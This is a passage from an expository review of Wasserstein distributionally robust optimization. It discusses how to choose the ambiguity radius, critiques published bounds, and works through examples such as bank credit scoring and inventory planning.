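$$\sqrt{2\kappa L}\,\big(\eta\,W_1(P,Q)+\tfrac14\big),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are joint distributions of inputs and labels, and $\kappa$, $L$ and $\eta$ are constants of the problem. With $\kappa=1$ and $L=2$, the bound is 50 percentage points even if there is no shift at all. Jensen's inequality, applied one step earlier in their proof, would give $\sqrt{2\kappa L\,\eta\,W_1(P,Q)}$, which does go to zero. Coverage improved on nine data sets, so the mapping seems useful in practice. However, learning it takes labelled data from populations that resemble the new one.

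**Learning guarantees.** Li and colleagues ask how a robustly trained model performs on one particular new population, at $W_1$ distance $D$ from the old one. Their bound on its excess loss, meaning the loss above the best possible on that population, has the form

$$L\max(D-r,\,0)+C(r)+\text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

The first term is the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the new population to the ball. It shrinks as the radius $r$ grows, while the penalty for extra caution, $C(r)$, rises. When the loss has a Lipschitz constant, a radius that is slightly too small does limited harm. The bank's score changes by at most 0.02 per point, so if the true shift is 4 points and the certificate covers 3, the average score can move by at most another 0.02. An approval rate has no such limit, because an arbitrarily small shift can flip a decision.

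Li and colleagues take the radius from outside knowledge, citing a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. If the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, they recommend a ball of that size. If the analyst knows the direction but may badly underestimate the size, they find that it can be better to set a target loss and limit how fast the loss grows with distance, which means reducing the fragility described earlier. They applied both approaches to deciding how much stock to hold when demand will probably rise. With cheap advance orders, the target-loss approach cost less when the assumed rise was much too small. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the assumed rise was too large.

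Using several old populations can narrow down what the new population could be. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) puts a ball around each and keeps only the distributions that lie in all of them. Each radius is a known limit on the distance from that source to the new population, plus an allowance for sampling error. The limits are again assumptions, and if one is too small, the intersection may exclude the new population or be empty.

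Making the radius larger to be safe can also bring in misleading populations, because a ball grows in every direction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives an example in which the old and new data have different features, so the analyst must construct an estimate of the new population to use as the ball's centre. The estimate is so poor that any ball around it that contains the true population also contains a misleading one. The suggested remedy is to compare distances within each data set, which changes the shape of the set of populations considered instead of its size.

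A bank with eleven years of applications could instead measure the ten shifts between consecutive years, using the same features and ground metric each time, and take the largest as its radius. If next year's shift is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven shifts, the chance that it exceeds all ten earlier ones is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Sampling noise would inflate the measured distances when there are many features. The calculation fails if next year is unlike the past, for example if it brings the first recession since the records began.
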